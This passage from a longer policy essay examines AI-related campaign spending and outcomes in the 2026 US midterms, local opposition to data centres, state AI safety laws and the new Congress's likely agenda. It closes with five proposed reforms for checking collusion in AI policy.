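Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI campaign groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the money came from super PACs, which may raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates.

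The largest industry network, Leading the Future, said in April that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It used the race narrative in its statement of purpose, promising to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", as Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports. The table draws on Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026).

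| Groups | Main backers | What they want | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light rules, and one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost three competitive races, won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic | Binding safety rules for developers | Its Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make the industry's money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

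The industry's groups spent less on these races than their critics did, $27.9 million against $44.4 million by Gage's count. Brendan Steinhauser was therefore wrong about campaign spending when he told POGO that all the money was against regulation. But much of the money for regulation also came from a developer, since Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. OpenAI's president and Anthropic were funding opposite sides, which partners in a logroll would have little reason to do.

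Campaign groups often claim high success rates by backing candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that claimed a 92% success rate. It won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. AI groups avoided close contests too. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

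The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future, the industry network, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Analysts warn against treating November as a vote on AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think AI mattered mostly by adding to voters' worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but people are more likely to say an issue matters when a pollster raises it than to name it themselves.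 Gage also points out that most of the defeated targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so the effect of the campaign money is hard to separate from that of the national swing.

Even so, the results may change how politicians behave. A campaign group has influence partly because members of Congress fear that it will spend against them. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects members to fear the industry's groups less after those groups lost in public.

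### Data centres, state laws and resignations

Local votes on data centres are the clearest example of open politics checking the industry. Voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures, most of which restricted or banned new sites. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

This fits Snyder's account of why democracies learn. People near a data centre can see it, and they can compare this year's electricity bill with last year's. Democrats also stood to gain from their opposition. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that Democratic campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, about five times what the industry's groups spent on candidates. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews won after calling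 her opponent "Data Center Darline".

Voters were objecting to local costs, though, and many would accept data centres on better terms. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% when the pollsters offered standards as an alternative. A company that paid for its own power and water might satisfy its neighbours without slowing the race.

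Critics have also been able to influence policy through state legislatures. A year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California passed a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law, which Bores co-wrote. Only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey would stop states from regulating AI. The institute campaigns for stronger rules, so its survey may be slanted, but Congress has twice refused to block state laws, which suggests that legislators saw public opinion in much the same way.

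Employees who resign can reveal information that companies would prefer to keep private. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he risked losing shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI stopped demanding such promises after journalists reported on them. Hashim and colleagues report that in October 2026 he was publicly urging Dario Amodei to slow down without waiting for competitors. Former employees can tell voters about dangers inside a company, but they have no special knowledge of China.

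### What the new Congress may do

The outgoing Republican Congress mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that sets tough safety standards and requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. The day after the election, he thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With 56 senators, they would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Trump could probably still block the bill. Hashim thinks he might sign it, partly because AI companies are softening their opposition.

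Democrats will also be able to demand documents and testimony. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that members have promised, including some into data centres and the White House's ties to industry. These investigations could produce private records of who promised what to whom, which is the evidence the case for a logroll most lacks.

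The most prominent of the promised investigations would push policy towards more confrontation with China. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker of the House, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department, which are accused of letting China get too many chips. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that Democrats also want to prevent harm from AI, so the same Congress could restrain developers at home while tightening the limits on China.

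### What voters cannot check

The public has little way to test the main claim behind the race. Intelligence agencies keep most of their evidence about Chinese AI secret. Developers keep their strongest models to themselves, so outsiders can't measure the American lead either. Since only a few companies can train such models, a researcher who doubts one company's claims has few others to ask.

Many outside experts also depend on interested parties. Developers control access to their models and offer some of the best-paid jobs in the field. Coefficient Giving, a major source of money for independent work, has strong views about AI risk. Even Gage's spending totals for the 2026 campaign come from a tracker run by Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds. The experts may still be right, but these ties leave fewer people who can check a claim without risking their income.

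Public debate tests a claim only if someone prominent disputes it. Newsweek rated every member of Congress and found that the two parties' average positions were close on national security and regulation but far apart on data centres. The campaign group Leading the Future warned that regulation would help China, while the main backer of Public First, another group, wants tighter chip controls. No large AI campaign group represented voters who wanted less rivalry with China.

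### A cartel inside a democracy?

Snyder's types describe whole political systems, but a single policy area can be much less open than the country as a whole. The judgments in this table are inferences.

| Part of AI policy | Who bears most of the cost | What outsiders can see | Effect of open politics so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Neighbours and electricity customers | Sites, bills, water use | Strong, through local votes |
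| Rules for developers | The public, if a model causes harm | Released models and some accidents | Moderate, through state laws and perhaps a federal one |
| Chip exports | Nvidia, and manufacturers when China retaliates | The rules and Nvidia's sales, but little about smuggling | Mostly pressure for tighter limits |
| Military and intelligence use | Taxpayers, and people whom mistakes harm | Some contracts, few results | Weak |

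Military and intelligence use of AI comes closest to a cartelized domain. A few agencies and suppliers hold the information, officials can make large changes without a vote, and neither party made it a major issue in November. But each group in Snyder's cartelized systems is strong enough to demand its share, and Anthropic was not strong enough to do so.

The rest of AI policy is more open, and the companies have lost important fights in it. Voters have the most influence over costs they can see at home. They have the least influence over how officials judge China, which matters most for whether the race goes too far.

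### Five remedies

Several reforms could make correction easier. Snyder did not propose them for AI, and matching each one to a step in his theory is an inference.

An independent assessment of Chinese AI would weaken the interested groups' control of the facts. Congress could hire analysts who sell no AI and run no export controls, give them access to the classified evidence, and have them publish their estimate of the gap between American and Chinese AI and how sure they are. This would help even if there is no coalition, because honest officials also misjudge rivals. The main objection is that independent analysts may lack the facts too, as the CIA did during the missile gap. Outsiders can also have an agenda. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of hawks called Team B reassess Soviet power, and they exaggerated it more than the agency's own analysts had.

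Fuller disclosure of lobbying and contracts would make trades harder to hide. Existing rules leave gaps. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites Sledge's report that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog's allegation that this broke disclosure rules. Publicity can have an effect. Andrews's campaign shows that a candidate can turn an opponent's support for data centres against her. But a favour between people who trust each other may leave nothing to disclose. Publishing the terms of military contracts could also help foreign intelligence services.

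Limits on moving between agencies and firms would make informal bargains harder. An official who had to wait two years before joining a supplier would have less reason to please it. But many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them, and an agency that could not hire them would lack their expertise and have to rely more on what those companies told it. Such limits also would not prevent personal influence, such as David Sacks's over the May order after he had left the White House.

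If Congress voted separately on each measure in a package, partners could not hide an unpopular programme inside a popular bill. In the invented example with three programmes, each would have failed on its own. Legislators could still trade votes, though, by promising to support one another's bills. Separate votes would also block some useful compromises, such as a federal law that combined strict safety standards with limits on state rules. The larger problem is that much of AI policy never reaches a vote. The Action Plan, Hegseth's memorandum and the November chip rule all came from the executive branch.

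Direct talks with China could reduce the fear behind the argument that all the partners share. An essay from the Kroc Institute, a peace studies centre at the University of Notre Dame, suggests that countries unwilling to sign a treaty could begin with voluntary safeguards, alone or in pairs. Talks would also let American officials test their beliefs about what China wants. The usual objection is that China could promise restraint and carry on in secret, and neither country has a reliable way to inspect the other's training runs. Talks on narrower matters, such as warning each other about AI accidents, would need less trust but would do less to slow the race.
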